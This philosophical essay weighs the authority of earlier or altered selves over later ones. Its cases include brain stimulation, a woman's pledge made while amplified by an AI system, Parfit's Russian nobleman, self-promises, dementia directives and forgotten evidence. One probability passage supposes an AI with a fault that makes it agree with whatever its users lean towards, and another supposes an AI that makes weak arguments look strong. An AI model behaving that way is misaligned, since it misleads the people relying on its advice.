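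This is a good reply about autonomy, but Kelly's approval can be fully her own and still be poor evidence that she has improved. Suppose a hundred people have the procedure, and it improves fifty of them and makes fifty worse. It also leaves nearly everyone satisfied, so that 48 of those who improved and 45 of those who got worse approve of their new selves. Then about 52% of the people who approve (48 of 93) have improved, hardly more than the 50% we would have guessed without asking. Disapproval would be better evidence, since five of the seven people who disapprove have got worse.

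The old Kelly's approval has a clear advantage because the procedure can't have caused it. If she had written down beforehand what would count as an improvement, such as finishing more projects or losing her temper less often, Larry could check the list afterwards. But the list wouldn't cover changes she didn't foresee. Her old standards also had causes she didn't choose, and she would be using them to judge a life she had never lived. The unaltered person may even be the worse judge. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* points out that stimulation can sometimes help people to reflect, by relieving pain or weakening a compulsion. Someone whose compulsion returns when the device goes off is in a poor position to judge whether she is better with it on.

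In Witt's solution, as Varelius reports it, the earlier self rates the quality of life before the intervention, the later self rates it afterwards, and the two ratings count equally. The earlier self alone decides how much the change of identity matters. Letting each self rate the life it knows seems fair. But giving the earlier self sole say over the change of identity can let it decide the outcome, and Varelius asks why the later self should need its approval.

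In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) judge authenticity over time and by a person's values, so a single moment of approval would not be enough. On an account like theirs, a reversible change has an advantage over a permanent one. If Kelly could switch her device off for a month and still wanted it back, her approval would count for more because it would no longer depend on the device being on.

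### Cross-checking an AI-assisted decision

Ines could have tried something similar. She could have written down how much she would give away, and why, before opening the AI system. She could have done the same on the third evening, again after a week without the AI, and again after a new session that started without the old transcript. If she gave roughly the same answer each time, she would have little to worry about.

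In her case she probably wouldn't. Following either her earliest answer or the one she gives in her normal state would mean no pledge, because she gives both without the AI. Following her latest answer would make the pledge depend on whether she had used the AI that day, so whoever chose the day of signing would in effect choose the outcome. Changing the offer looks more promising. She might be willing, with or without the AI, to give a twentieth of her income for one year and then reconsider. But if the argument for a fifth was sound, the children would get only a quarter of what they should have had that year.

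One condition for cross-checking is that switching the help back on roughly restores the earlier state. A stimulator usually meets this condition, but an AI system may not. A new conversation can go differently because Ines opens with a different question or because the company has changed the model. If she ran six new sessions, began three of them by arguing against the gift, and all six ended near a fifth, she would know that the result didn't depend on how one conversation happened to go, but she would still miss a mistake common to all six.

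Memory is another condition. Stimulation of most brain areas is not known to affect memory, so Ruth can usually recall why she wanted the smaller operation, and the written record only gives her a more neutral account of her reasons. Ines also has a record, but she can't follow it without the AI. The confrontation would therefore be one-sided, because she could assess both sets of reasons only while using the AI.

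The procedure also assumes that the person can answer the question in both states. Ines can think about whether strangers should come before her family with or without the AI, so it would be worth asking her several times over a few months. But suppose the argument for the pledge depends on a statistical correction that she can't understand unaided, however long she tries. Then her unaided "no" wouldn't count as a second opinion on that argument, just as anything Margaret might say during a seizure wouldn't. The discrepancy between Ines's answers would be more like a threshold effect, and by Meier and D'Sa's rule we should ask her with the AI on.

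English law wouldn't treat her that way. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can have capacity for a simple decision and lack it for a harder one, but only if an impairment of the mind or brain explains the difference, and Ines has none. Her capacity might also be hard to judge in practice. Leentjens and his colleagues could see which of their patient's states was the competent one, because in the other he was megalomaniac and deep in debt. Someone talking to Ines on the third evening might not be able to tell whether she understood the statistics or had only learned to talk about them fluently.

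Richter suggests a condition for brain devices that could extend to Ines's case. A person may leave some strategic decisions to a device as long as she can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does, but she cannot delegate moral ones. Ines could stop the AI at any point, which would protect her from further persuasion but wouldn't help her assess an argument she had already accepted.

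She would do best to cross-check before she sends the pledge. If she discovers a discrepancy afterwards, she will know she made a promise she would no longer make, but the charity may already have hired the nurse.

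## Parfit's Russian nobleman and promises to oneself

Ines might have protected her pledge by asking a friend to refuse any later request to cancel it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who asks this of his wife. He will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard her husband as only a "corrupted later self".

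In Parfit's example, a young Russian nobleman signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and she promises him that she won't give it, even if he later asks her to. By middle age he has lost his ideals and wants to keep the land, so he tells her that he releases her from the promise. His judgement is sound, but Parfit thinks she could still plausibly believe that her promise holds.

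The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, and Parfit accepts this even when the promise was worded to prevent it. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But a friend who has promised never to give a man cigarettes may refuse when he begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian's judgement is not clouded in this way, so his wife can refuse him only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

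### Identity as a matter of degree

Parfit argues that there is such a sense. On his account, no deep further fact makes someone the same person throughout life. Memories, intentions and traits of character connect a person at one time with the same person at another, directly or through overlapping chains, and these connections are what matters. They come in degrees, so a person has nearly as many connections to herself next month as to herself tomorrow, but far fewer to herself in forty years. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose history we can describe more accurately if we first divide it, as with the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union. Saying that both were Russia is true but tells us little.

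Parfit thinks a person's responsibility for past actions can weaken as his psychological connections to his earlier self weaken. Suppose a man of ninety, who has deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize, confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit suggests that he may no longer deserve punishment. Similarly, a promise may bind someone less as he grows less like the person who made it. Parfit regards this as plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it. He also thinks people can reasonably accept or reject the extreme position that past commitments never bind anyone.

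### Did the young man have the right?

If the middle-aged Russian is a different self, his wife's promise resembles one made to a dying man about his children, because the only person who could have released her from it is gone. But in that case, the young man seems to have given away an inheritance that belonged to somebody else.

Parfit sees part of this difficulty. He notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help you and your children. It is less clear that I can promise on behalf of my later selves, since people can commit only themselves. Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that this principle undoes the example. If one self can't bind another, the young man could sign away the land only if the same self were still around to inherit it, and that self would never ask for it back.

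One might reply that the deed is a gift, not a promise, and that parents often give away property their children had hoped to inherit. But those parents own the property, while the young Russian doesn't own the estates yet. If the older man is someone else, the young Russian is more like a man who signs away what his brother is due to receive.

Beck also points out that if some twenty years have turned the husband into a new self, they have probably done the same to his wife, who then needn't keep a promise her earlier self made. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, since she made the promise to her whole husband and not just to the socialist in him. Beck thinks no one can tell whether the two cancel out. He adds that marriage vows lapse at death, so if the young husband has "died", his wife is a widow, and nobody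 can revoke the deed, because revoking it requires a wife's consent.

Parfit anticipates the worry that people will divide up their lives to suit themselves. A man who robbed a bank this morning can't escape blame by saying that a past self did it, because nobody would believe he meant it. The wife does mean it. She loves the young man she married and feels that giving in would betray him. This explains her loyalty, but it doesn't show that the older man has lost his claim to the land, and he never agreed to her way of dividing his life. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit gives the older man another ground for complaint. He says that future selves are like future generations, who have no vote on what we do to them, and that we should not do to them what it would be wrong to do to other people. His example is a boy who takes up smoking, but taking a stranger's inheritance for a good cause would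 normally be wrong too. Beck seems to me to have the better argument, because if the gap between the two selves would free the wife from the older man's authority, it would also free the older man from the young man's.

### How far apart are the two Ineses?

Ines doesn't need to settle that dispute, because only a week separates her two selves. She has the same job, temperament and brother, and she remembers the weekend. She has lost her grasp of an argument. Parfit, discussing punishment, says that "mere loss of memory does seem insufficient" to make someone less answerable for what he did, and he gives more weight to changes of character.

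Her change of values might count as a change of character. But if the old ranking returns, the self who signed the pledge differs from the Ines of the decades before and after. The young Russian calls his ideals essential to him, and presumably he had held them for some time. It would be strange for Ines to say that about a ranking she had adopted that evening. If we counted her amplified self as a separate person, that person would have existed for three days and committed a fifth of someone else's income.

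Her friend is therefore in much the same position as the general's troops. If Ines calmly tells her to forget the whole thing, the friend is free to do so. Even if Ines reasons less well without the AI, that isn't clouded judgement in Parfit's sense. If it were, nobody could have released anyone from a promise before such systems existed.

### Why a promise to oneself seems empty

Suppose there is no friend and the pledge never left the desk drawer. If Ines has promised anyone, she has promised herself. The philosopher Marcus Singer (1959) gave the standard argument that she can't have done so. If I have a duty to someone, that person has a right against me and can release me by giving it up. But no one can release himself from an obligation, so no one has duties to himself. Singer concluded that what we call a promise to oneself is only an emphatic way of expressing determination.

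Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, traces the idea back to Hobbes, who held that a sovereign is not subject to the laws because he can repeal any that trouble him: "he is free, that can be free when he will". Muñoz sides with G. A. Cohen, who replied that the law applies to the sovereign until he repeals it. A student who can drop a class at any time must still attend until she drops it. Connie Rosati makes the same point about promises. If you promise me something, I can release you whenever I like, but that doesn't mean you were never bound.

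This shows that a promise to oneself is coherent, but might still be useless. Muñoz concedes that a duty one can waive so easily gives one no reason to comply. He imagines promising a friend a lift home from the airport when he knows that she would happily let him off. He has a duty to give her the lift, but the duty gives him no reason to drive there rather than ring her and be excused. He supports this with the principle that the force of a reason for doing something can't depend on whether one does it. If he is right, Ines's promise to herself holds until she decides to spend the money on something else, but gives her no reason not to decide that.

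Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks this concedes too much. Muñoz's duty to his friend ends only if he asks first, not whenever he fails to turn up, so until he asks, he has a reason to go. Schaab also describes a painter, Francis, who destroys his best picture because his brother has sneered at it, and afterwards blames himself. His self-blame seems appropriate, but it would make no sense if destroying the picture had automatically excused him from any duty to keep it.

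Schaab's solution is that releasing oneself is harder than it sounds. He draws on the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina, who compares a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist who does so after carefully weighing the risks. Kanygina thinks only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself, because only she endorses the decision on reflection and in line with her deeper commitments. Schaab's own earlier proposal ties these duties to roles. For example, a man who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't waive that duty just because he wants to play video games.

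I find this convincing for everyday promises. It means that a promise to oneself at least rules out casual cancellation. But someone then has to judge which cancellations are casual. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, identifies the real difficulty as telling whether a person has released herself or simply broken her word. Rosati thinks people can tell the difference, and that such promises matter because they help give us effective authority over ourselves. Dannenberg (2015), in *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others*, sees their purpose as preserving and protecting one's values, which needn't involve distrusting oneself. This purpose fits the Russian better than Ines, who had held her new values for one evening.

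### Who can release someone who promised while amplified?

If Ines owes the promise to her present self, she can release herself as long as she does it carefully. She can do this even though she no longer knows why she made the promise, because people can give up a claim without knowing its history. If a colleague insists that he owes you fifty pounds and you have forgotten what for, you can still tell him to keep the money. Ines knows the terms of her promise and what she would give up by keeping it. That is enough to make the release valid, but it doesn't show that the release is wise.

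According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Hill finds nothing suspicious in releasing oneself from a promise in response to unexpected new information. Schaab gives a similar example of someone who promises herself to save for a laptop and then gets a rise. Ines has no new information of this kind, so a stricter view that allowed only such releases would require her to keep paying until she got some.

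Alternatively, Ines might owe the promise to the self who made it, in which case nobody can release her, because that self no longer exists. Schaab doubts that a past self could ever use the power to release her, since it would have to waive the duty before there was anyone for the duty to bind. A promise made over a long weekend would then bind Ines as permanently as a promise made to the dead.

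Paul Schofield, whom Schaab criticises, thinks people owe things to themselves at other times in their lives, because they can look at a choice from a later point of view and legitimately object to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he uses the Russian as an example: the young man wrongs himself by restricting his own future choices. On that view, the unamplified Ines has a complaint against the pledge. But Schofield's theory has trouble with ordinary sacrifices. Muñoz mentions a patient who agrees to have his wisdom teeth out. He will be groggy and sore, and he can't now consent from the point of view of the man in the chair, yet he does nothing wrong by agreeing. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, objects more generally to dividing people up like this, because a person has interests beyond those of the individual parts.

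Ines's present self is therefore the most plausible holder of the power of release, unless she has given it to someone else. Muñoz mentions a case in which the person who receives a promise transfers the right of release to a third party, and the Russian's deed has a similar legal effect. Ines could have left the decision to her brother, who knows her well and can ask her awkward questions, although as a family member he would also gain if she cancelled. If she did send the pledge, the charity still has the power to release her from it.

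### Plans and resolutions

Even if Singer is right and Ines has only made a firm resolution, she may have reason to stick to it. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman, 2010) distinguishes the authority people claim for a judgement from the authority they claim when they commit themselves to acting on it. People have to be able to justify a judgement when others ask, and Ines's judgement failed that test when her brother asked, but her commitment could in principle survive the failure.

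Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how. People make plans in outline, fill in the details later, and make other decisions that depend on those plans. If Ines has turned down a larger flat and set up a monthly payment, reconsidering the pledge means reconsidering those decisions too, which usually isn't worth it. *Making Up One's Self* describes a similar way of saving effort, a division of deliberative labour in which a person endorses her own past assessment and acts on it without repeating all the reasoning. Ines could do the same, but she would need some grounds for endorsing the assessment.

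Bratman also proposed a test for sticking to a plan in the face of temptation, which is whether the person would be glad at the end of it that she had followed through, and would regret it if she hadn't. Someone who resolves to have one glass of wine at dinner usually passes, because the temptation lasts an hour and the next morning she agrees with her earlier self. Ines's plan runs for the rest of her working life, and she will be unamplified when she looks back on it, so the result of the test depends on what her ordinary self thinks. She may well be glad, if she has met some of the children or read good studies of the treatment.

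Richard Holton's account is more favourable to the pledge. He treats a resolution as an intention that a person forms to resist desires she expects to have later. Those desires often change her judgement too. Parfit, in *Rationality and Time*, describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, to get the pain over with, and then reversing the decision when the moment comes. If he reconsiders then, he will give in, so he does better not to. Holton's rules of thumb are roughly that people should not reconsider a resolution if they are facing the very temptation it was meant to resist, or if their judgement is now worse than when they made it. They should reconsider if their original reasons no longer hold, or if they find an important mistake in them.

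Ines's first payment is due, and she is tempted to keep the money. If the AI really helped, her judgement is also worse than it was. Both are reasons to leave the pledge alone. She can't apply the rules for reopening it, because she can't tell whether her reasons still hold. Taken literally, Holton's advice implies that she should keep paying for as long as she goes without the AI.

I don't think she should follow it that far. Refusing to reconsider at the dinner table is reasonable because one can reconsider the next morning, when one's judgement has recovered. Ines can't expect such a recovery. If she never reconsiders, a mistake in the original argument will stay hidden. She can reasonably refuse to reopen the matter on the day a payment falls due, while setting aside a quiet weekend each year to reconsider it.

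### Does rationality demand consistency over time?

Some philosophers think an intention places no demand on the later self. On this time-slice view, what is rational for Ines today depends only on her present state, so her past intentions matter only as far as they affect it. A similar view about belief treats past selves like other people. Doody (2019) explains in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that, on the time-slice view, being rational means doing what makes most sense from one's own perspective, and what a person wanted last week isn't part of her perspective now.

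The obvious objection is that some sequences of choices look foolish even though each choice made sense at the time, as when someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. Doody tries to explain why such behaviour would look irrational even if the time-slice view were true, and leaves open whether it is. He compares two game shows. In one, a contestant knows that box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She has to put a $50 voucher in one box before choosing which to take home. She slightly prefers the beach but thinks there is a 30% chance that she will change her mind, so the voucher is worth $35 to her on average in box B and $15 in box A. She puts it in B, then suddenly fancies skiing, takes A, and loses the voucher.

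In the other show, she doesn't know which holiday is in which box, but there is a five-in-six chance that the one she prefers is in B. She puts the voucher there and is unlucky. She has again lost $50 on a sensible bet, but nobody would call her irrational. According to Doody, the difference is that in the first show she could have hidden that anything had gone wrong by taking box B. People want to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, partly because others prefer steady partners, and she passed up an easy chance to tell one.

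If Doody is right, we should be wary of Ines's feeling that she would be foolish to drop the pledge so soon. She has just had an embarrassing conversation with her brother, and paying could make what she did that weekend look like a considered decision. That may justify one payment, but it has nothing to do with the merits of the gift.

DiGiovanni argues in an essay on decision theory that merely intending one's later self to do something neither binds nor rationally obliges that self, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. A critic could object that everyone acts on earlier intentions, since some time always passes between deciding and doing. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in between. In his main case, the later self has seen something the earlier self could not. Ines's later self has lost something instead, which makes her earlier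 decision more useful as evidence. That gives her a reason to trust her amplified self's judgement, as she might trust a well-informed friend's, but she would have that reason even if she had formed no intention.

### Dementia directives

Advance directives for dementia are the closest medical parallel to Ines, because an abler earlier self leaves instructions for a later self who will not regain those abilities. Ulysses, P and Verbeek's office worker, by contrast, all expect their good judgement to come back. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a patient called Margo, who had serious, permanent dementia and seemed happy. Suppose that years earlier, with full capacity, she had refused treatment for any life-threatening illness she might develop once she had dementia. Now she has such an illness and says she wants treatment.

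Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their interest in living by their convictions about what makes a life good. The earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole and the later Margo can't, so he gave the earlier one authority over both stages. Rebecca Dresser objected that the later Margo is the one who will live or die. Healthy people are poor at predicting what they would find bearable, and many don't care whether their lives form a coherent story. Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's view of what dementia takes away. Many patients with Alzheimer's disease can no longer survey their whole lives but still value things, meaning they think those things are worth caring about and don't merely want them. Jaworska held that this is enough to give their present wishes authority.

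Her argument is far stronger for Ines, who can value things, survey her life and hold down a job. Dresser's point about prediction applies too, since the amplified Ines had never lived on four-fifths of her income. Even Dworkin's reasoning does not favour the abler self here. He gave the earlier Margo authority because she spoke for the convictions of a lifetime, whereas Ines's pledge goes against her own lifelong convictions.

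### What 1,445 Americans would do

In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues put a version of Margo's case to 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Each participant considered either themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin. They first learned or chose whether that person, while healthy, wanted to be treated for a fatal but treatable illness if they later lost much of their mental ability. They then watched a thirty-second time-lapse film of nature, meant to suggest that years had passed. In the second part, the person was in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and wanted the opposite. The person seemed generally happy if they now wanted treatment, and depressed if they now refused it. Participants had to say whether to follow the earlier wish or the later one.

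| Person in the story | Followed the later wish when it was to refuse treatment | Followed the later wish when it was to have treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 64% | 78% |
| Best friend | 63% | 77% |
| Self | 54% | 59% |

Most people followed the later wish in every version, contrary to the traditional view in law and bioethics. People followed the earlier wish more often when the story was about them, but even then only 41% to 46% did so. Young (2024) correctly reports this difference in *What would they want?*, but the wording could leave the impression that most people held themselves to their earlier wishes.

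Participants were also less likely to think that they would still be their "true self" with dementia (about half) than that a friend or stranger would (59% to 75%). Toomey and colleagues suggest that people notice the contrast with their present selves, which they know from the inside, but assume that others carry on much as before. In most versions, those who thought the true self had survived were more likely to follow the later wish. This is only a correlation, though, and it didn't appear when people imagined themselves or a friend refusing treatment in old age.

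A simpler explanation may account for part of the gap. Everyone who answered about themselves was healthy, so the earlier self was judging its own case, and no one answered as the patient. To find out how far amplified people would claim authority over their later selves, researchers would have to ask them while they are amplified and again afterward. The answers on the third evening might well be firmer than those a week later.

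The participants were not a representative sample, and nobody in the story had put the earlier wish in writing, which might have given it more weight. Still, the version about a friend puts participants in a similar position to the Russian's wife, who has to choose between what someone once wanted and what he says now. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of participants sided with the friend's later wishes, even though he no longer recognised most of his family. They would presumably be at least as willing to listen to a healthy man who wanted to keep his land, or to a pharmacist who had reconsidered her pledge.

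## The investor who forgot why he invested

Economists usually advise people to ignore money they have already spent, since it is gone either way, and to consider only whether finishing the job is worth what finishing will cost. People often let past spending sway them anyway, which economists call the sunk cost fallacy. Britain and France, for example, kept paying for the Concorde airliner after they knew it would lose money. Baliga and Ely argue in *Mnemonomics* (2011) that letting past spending influence the decision can be sensible for someone who remembers what he spent but has forgotten why he thought it worth spending. Ines is in a similar position, because she knows she pledged a fifth of her income but no longer knows what persuaded her.

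### What a past payment reveals

Baliga and Ely's investor decides in two steps. He first estimates what a project will be worth when finished, learns what it costs to start, and either pays or drops the project. Later he learns the cost of finishing and decides whether to pay that too. With a perfect memory, he would ignore the first cost and finish whenever the second was below his estimate. But suppose he has forgotten the estimate and remembers only what he paid to start. He wouldn't have paid a lot for a project he thought was worth little, so a large payment is evidence that his estimate was high, and gives him a reason to finish.

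A doctoral student deciding whether to stay another year may not remember why she enrolled, but she knows she has put five years into the degree. Companies can also lose the reasons for a decision when managers leave. When Louis Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, he said he would carry out his predecessor's restructuring before trying anything else. Baliga and Ely suggest that he learned something from the plan about what his predecessor had known.

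If projects that are expensive to start tend to be expensive to run, a large initial payment can also be a reason to quit. An oil company that has drilled several costly wells, for example, should then expect extraction to be costly. Baliga and Ely use "Concorde effect" for the pull towards finishing and "pro-rata effect" for the pull towards quitting. In their experiment, they made the initial and later costs independent of each other and of the project's value, so that only the Concorde effect should appear.

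### The experiment

The participants were 100 MBA students at Northwestern University. After ten practice rounds, each considered 20 projects. A project was worth 7 or 12 points, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with both amounts equally likely in each case. Students knew the value and the starting cost when they decided whether to start, but learned the finishing cost only later.

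A project worth 7 that costs 6 to start is not worth starting. If finishing costs 1, the student only breaks even, and if it costs 10, she loses at least the 6 she has paid. All the other combinations are worth starting. So a student who started sensibly and sees that she paid 6 can infer that the value was 12, even if she has forgotten it, and she gains 2 points by finishing for 10. If she paid 1, she would have started the project whether it was worth 7 or 12, so she cannot infer which from the payment. The value is then 9.5 on average, and she should not pay 10 to finish.

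To make the students forget, Baliga and Ely had them decide whether to start each of the 20 projects before going back to finish any. At the starting stage, the screen showed two numbers, with a green box around the true value. At the finishing stage, the numbers reappeared without the box. If they were 7 and 12, the student had to remember or infer which was right, but if both were 12, she had nothing to remember. Baliga and Ely paid 20 randomly chosen students between $78 and $119, depending on their scores.

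When finishing cost only 1, students finished 950 projects out of 960, as they should have. These are the shares they finished when it cost 10:

| What the screen showed | Had paid 1 to start | Had paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 (value known) | 90% | 58% |
| 7 and 12 (value forgotten) | 34% | 43% |

Having paid more made students 33 points less likely to finish when they knew the value, but 9 points more likely when they had to remember it. The difference between the two effects, calculated before rounding, is 41 points with a standard error of 9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

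The swing is in the direction Baliga and Ely predicted, but the top row doesn't fit their theory. Finishing gained 2 points whatever the student had paid, so both figures should have been 100%. Many students seem to have added the 6 to the 10, compared 16 with 12, and quit. Baliga and Ely suggest that in ordinary life high early costs often signal overruns, so people get into the habit of abandoning expensive projects. They suggest that people use a different rule of thumb when they notice they have forgotten something. Testing this would take further experiments.

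The bottom row is weak evidence by itself, since a gap of 9 points could easily be chance (p = 0.183). Among students who had never quit a project they knew to be worth 12, the gap was 18 points, just short of the usual standard for significance. The figures are also far from the ideal of 0% and 100%. More than half of the students who had paid 6 gave up, although they should have inferred from the payment that they should go on. If people generally make so little use of their own past choices as evidence, Ines may be more likely to dismiss her pledge too quickly than to trust it too much.

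### What the size of the pledge tells Ines

A student can infer 12 from a payment of 6 because nobody sensible would pay 6 to start a project worth 7. Ines needs to ask how likely she would have been to pledge a fifth of her income if the case for it had been weak. Say she had an 80% chance of signing if the case was good and a 10% chance if it was weak. Her signature then multiplies the odds that the case was good by eight. But if she was exhilarated, or the AI kept encouraging her, she might have had a 60% chance of signing even if the case was weak, and then her signature raises the odds by only a third.

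The students also saw the true value on the screen, while Ines had only an argument. Her signature shows how good the case looked to her that evening, but if the AI was good at making weak cases look strong, the case may have been worse than she thought.

Her later payments would add nothing to this evidence. If she pays every month for ten years because she signed, she would have made the same payments whether the argument was good or bad. A doctoral student gets new evidence each summer that she thinks hard about whether to continue and decides to, but if she stays without reconsidering, she has only her original decision to go on.

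### When the two selves disagree

Ines could also spend an evening on the question without the AI. Suppose she now concludes that her factual belief, that treating schoolchildren for worms raises their earnings as adults, is wrong. She then has two verdicts to compare.

Suppose yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the amplified self gets such questions right 90% of the time and the unaided self 70%, and their errors are independent. The amplified self is right and the unaided self wrong in 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. They agree in the remaining 66%. So when they disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 that the amplified verdict is right, or about 79%. If Ines had no unaided verdict, the amplified one would have a 90% chance of being right.

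The weakest assumption is the 90%, because Ines doesn't know how accurate her amplified self was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has a fault that makes it agree with whatever its users are leaning towards, and that with the fault her amplified self is right only half the time. Her amplified self's average accuracy is then 70%, the same as her unamplified self's, and when the two disagree each is equally likely to be right. The disagreement also raises the chance of a fault from 50% to about 60%, because it would happen half the time with a faulty AI and only 34% of the time with a good one.

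New information can also reverse the result. A large study might come out a month later and find no effect on earnings. If that finding is five times as likely when the belief is false as when it is true, the odds in favour of the belief fall from 27:7 to 27:35, a chance of about 44%.

When the two selves disagree, a tendency to make the same errors strengthens the case for the amplified verdict, as long as each self's accuracy stays the same. If both rely on the same misleading newspaper article, they will make the same mistake and agree. Suppose they are both wrong at once in 8% of cases, rather than the 3% expected if their errors were independent. Then only the amplified self is right in 22% of cases, and only the unaided self in 2%. When they disagree, the amplified verdict is therefore 11 times as likely to be right as the unaided one.

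Shared errors do make agreement less reassuring. Two matching verdicts are right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent, but 89% of the time with the shared errors just described, which is no better than the amplified verdict alone. The same applies to asking the AI for a second opinion. A second session that was also 90% accurate and made independent mistakes would raise the odds against Ines's unaided verdict from 27:7 to about 35:1. If it only repeated the first session's mistakes, the odds would not change. Hedden makes the same point about testimony in *Time-Slice Rationality*. If Alice and Bob both tell you something, Bob's word counts for less once you learn that he got it from Alice.

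All of this assumes both selves are answering the same question. The MBA students wanted points at both stages. If the amplified Ines asked how her money could do the most good and the unaided Ines asks how much she can spare, both may be right. The odds therefore apply to her belief about earnings but not to her new ranking of values.

### Goldman's two Sallys

Philosophers have debated whether people who have forgotten their reasons for a belief are still justified in holding it. They call this the problem of forgotten evidence, and its best-known version is a pair of cases from Alvin Goldman. In one, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She later forgets where she learned this but still believes it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. People forget where they learned most things, so if forgetting made a belief unjustified,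 they would be justified in believing very little.

In the other case, Sally got the belief from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and has forgotten the source too. Goldman thinks this belief is unjustified. Yet the two Sallys could now be in the same state of mind, each remembering that broccoli is healthy and trusting her memory in general. If only one of them is justified, the difference must lie in the past.

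This is a problem for internalists, who hold that people with the same mental lives are equally justified in their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* illustrates their view with a woman who believes there are boxes in her basement. If a neighbour secretly steals them, she is still as justified as before, because nothing in her mind has changed. Externalists such as Goldman think that facts outside the mind can also matter to justification, including how reliable a source was.

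Ines remembers that her source was an AI system, but she doesn't know whether it is more like the newspaper or the tabloid on the economics of public health. On Goldman's view, whether her belief is justified already depends on the answer, even though she can't find it by searching her memory. She would do better to test the system, for instance by giving it twenty similar questions that economists have settled and counting its mistakes.

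### Can memory preserve a justification?

Many philosophers explain the first Sally's case by preservationism. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2017) defines this as the view that a belief that was justified when someone formed it stays justified while she retains it in memory, unless she has reason to doubt it. Preservationism would let Ines keep her belief without the argument, if the argument justified it on the third evening. Frise thinks the view is either false or much less useful than it seems.

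Frise imagines Brown, who learned a fact from a textbook called *United States History*, has forgotten where she learned it, and now hears that the book is full of falsehoods. If this news makes her belief unjustified, she cannot tell that it has, and another woman in exactly the same state of mind could hear the same news and stay justified because she learned the fact from a different book. If Brown's belief stays justified, she benefits from forgetting, since anyone who remembered using the book would have to reconsider the belief. Frise finds both results hard to accept.

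Brown's case also shows what could go wrong for Ines. If the AI company announces a fault next month, she will know which of her beliefs to doubt. If the announcement comes in ten years, she may take it as a fact that the treatment raises earnings and not connect the fault to that belief. Frise cites psychological studies showing that people are poor at remembering where their beliefs came from. Ines could guard against this by writing down which system she used and when.

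Another of Frise's cases concerns Smith, who has forgotten his evidence for a belief, and an exact mental duplicate of him who came into existence a moment ago with false memories. Preservationism can't explain how the duplicate's belief could be justified, because he has no past justification to preserve. If his belief is unjustified, he is worse off than Smith merely because he has been deceived. If it is justified, something in his present state must justify it, and the same thing could justify Smith's belief without past justification. Frise mentions a simpler theory, on which a stored belief can be justified if the person is disposed to recall it as something she knows. On that theory, it matters whether Ines now recalls the claim about earnings as a fact or only as something the AI once convinced her of.

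Frise also argues that someone who recalls a fact dimly has less justification for believing it than someone who recalls it vividly. It would then be odd if someone who could not recall it at all kept full justification. This problem affects Ines less, since she clearly remembers her conclusion and has forgotten only the argument for it.

### Keeping a belief because one has it

Perhaps a belief can be rational to keep even if it was formed badly. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, defends the view that merely having a belief makes it rational to keep it, unless one has a special reason to give it up. Suppose your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and you believed him but have long since forgotten that he was your source. The belief is false, and you should have known better than to accept it. But it now seems no different from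 your other memories about Rome and Carthage, so you have no more reason to drop it than to drop them. McGrath concludes that it is rational to keep it. He thinks preservationists get this case wrong because, as he defines them, they hold that an irrationally acquired belief stays irrational.

The philosopher David Christensen objects that this view, which McGrath calls conservatism, favours beliefs just because they are one's own. He imagines meeting a fish expert at a party while carrying a belief-downloader. The device scans both their brains, finds a point about fish on which they disagree, and replaces his belief with hers. Christensen thinks he should obviously switch it on. McGrath agrees, but compares this to asking the expert a question. Using the device is a good way to learn more about fish, but that doesn't show that the old belief was irrational before he used it.

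Ines has done something similar, though it took her three days and a lot of conversation. Conservatism now supports the new belief because she holds it, just as it would have supported her earlier opinion before the weekend. But if the new belief has faded since she talked to her brother, conservatism gives her no reason to recover it.

Conservatism also stops justifying a belief when there is good reason to think the belief was badly formed. For McGrath, this includes reasons the person hasn't noticed but could work out by ordinary thinking from what she already has in mind. His example is someone who remembers relying on the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely, and still thinks it was good reasoning. By contrast, the logician Gottlob Frege was rational to accept one of his axioms until Bertrand Russell told him it was false. Frege's own beliefs implied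 that it was false, but it took Russell's brilliance to see this.

By this standard, Ines is rational to keep her belief even if the argument contained an error that only a good statistician would find. She would not be rational to keep it if she remembered that the AI had relied on results from a single village and she had never wondered whether they held elsewhere.

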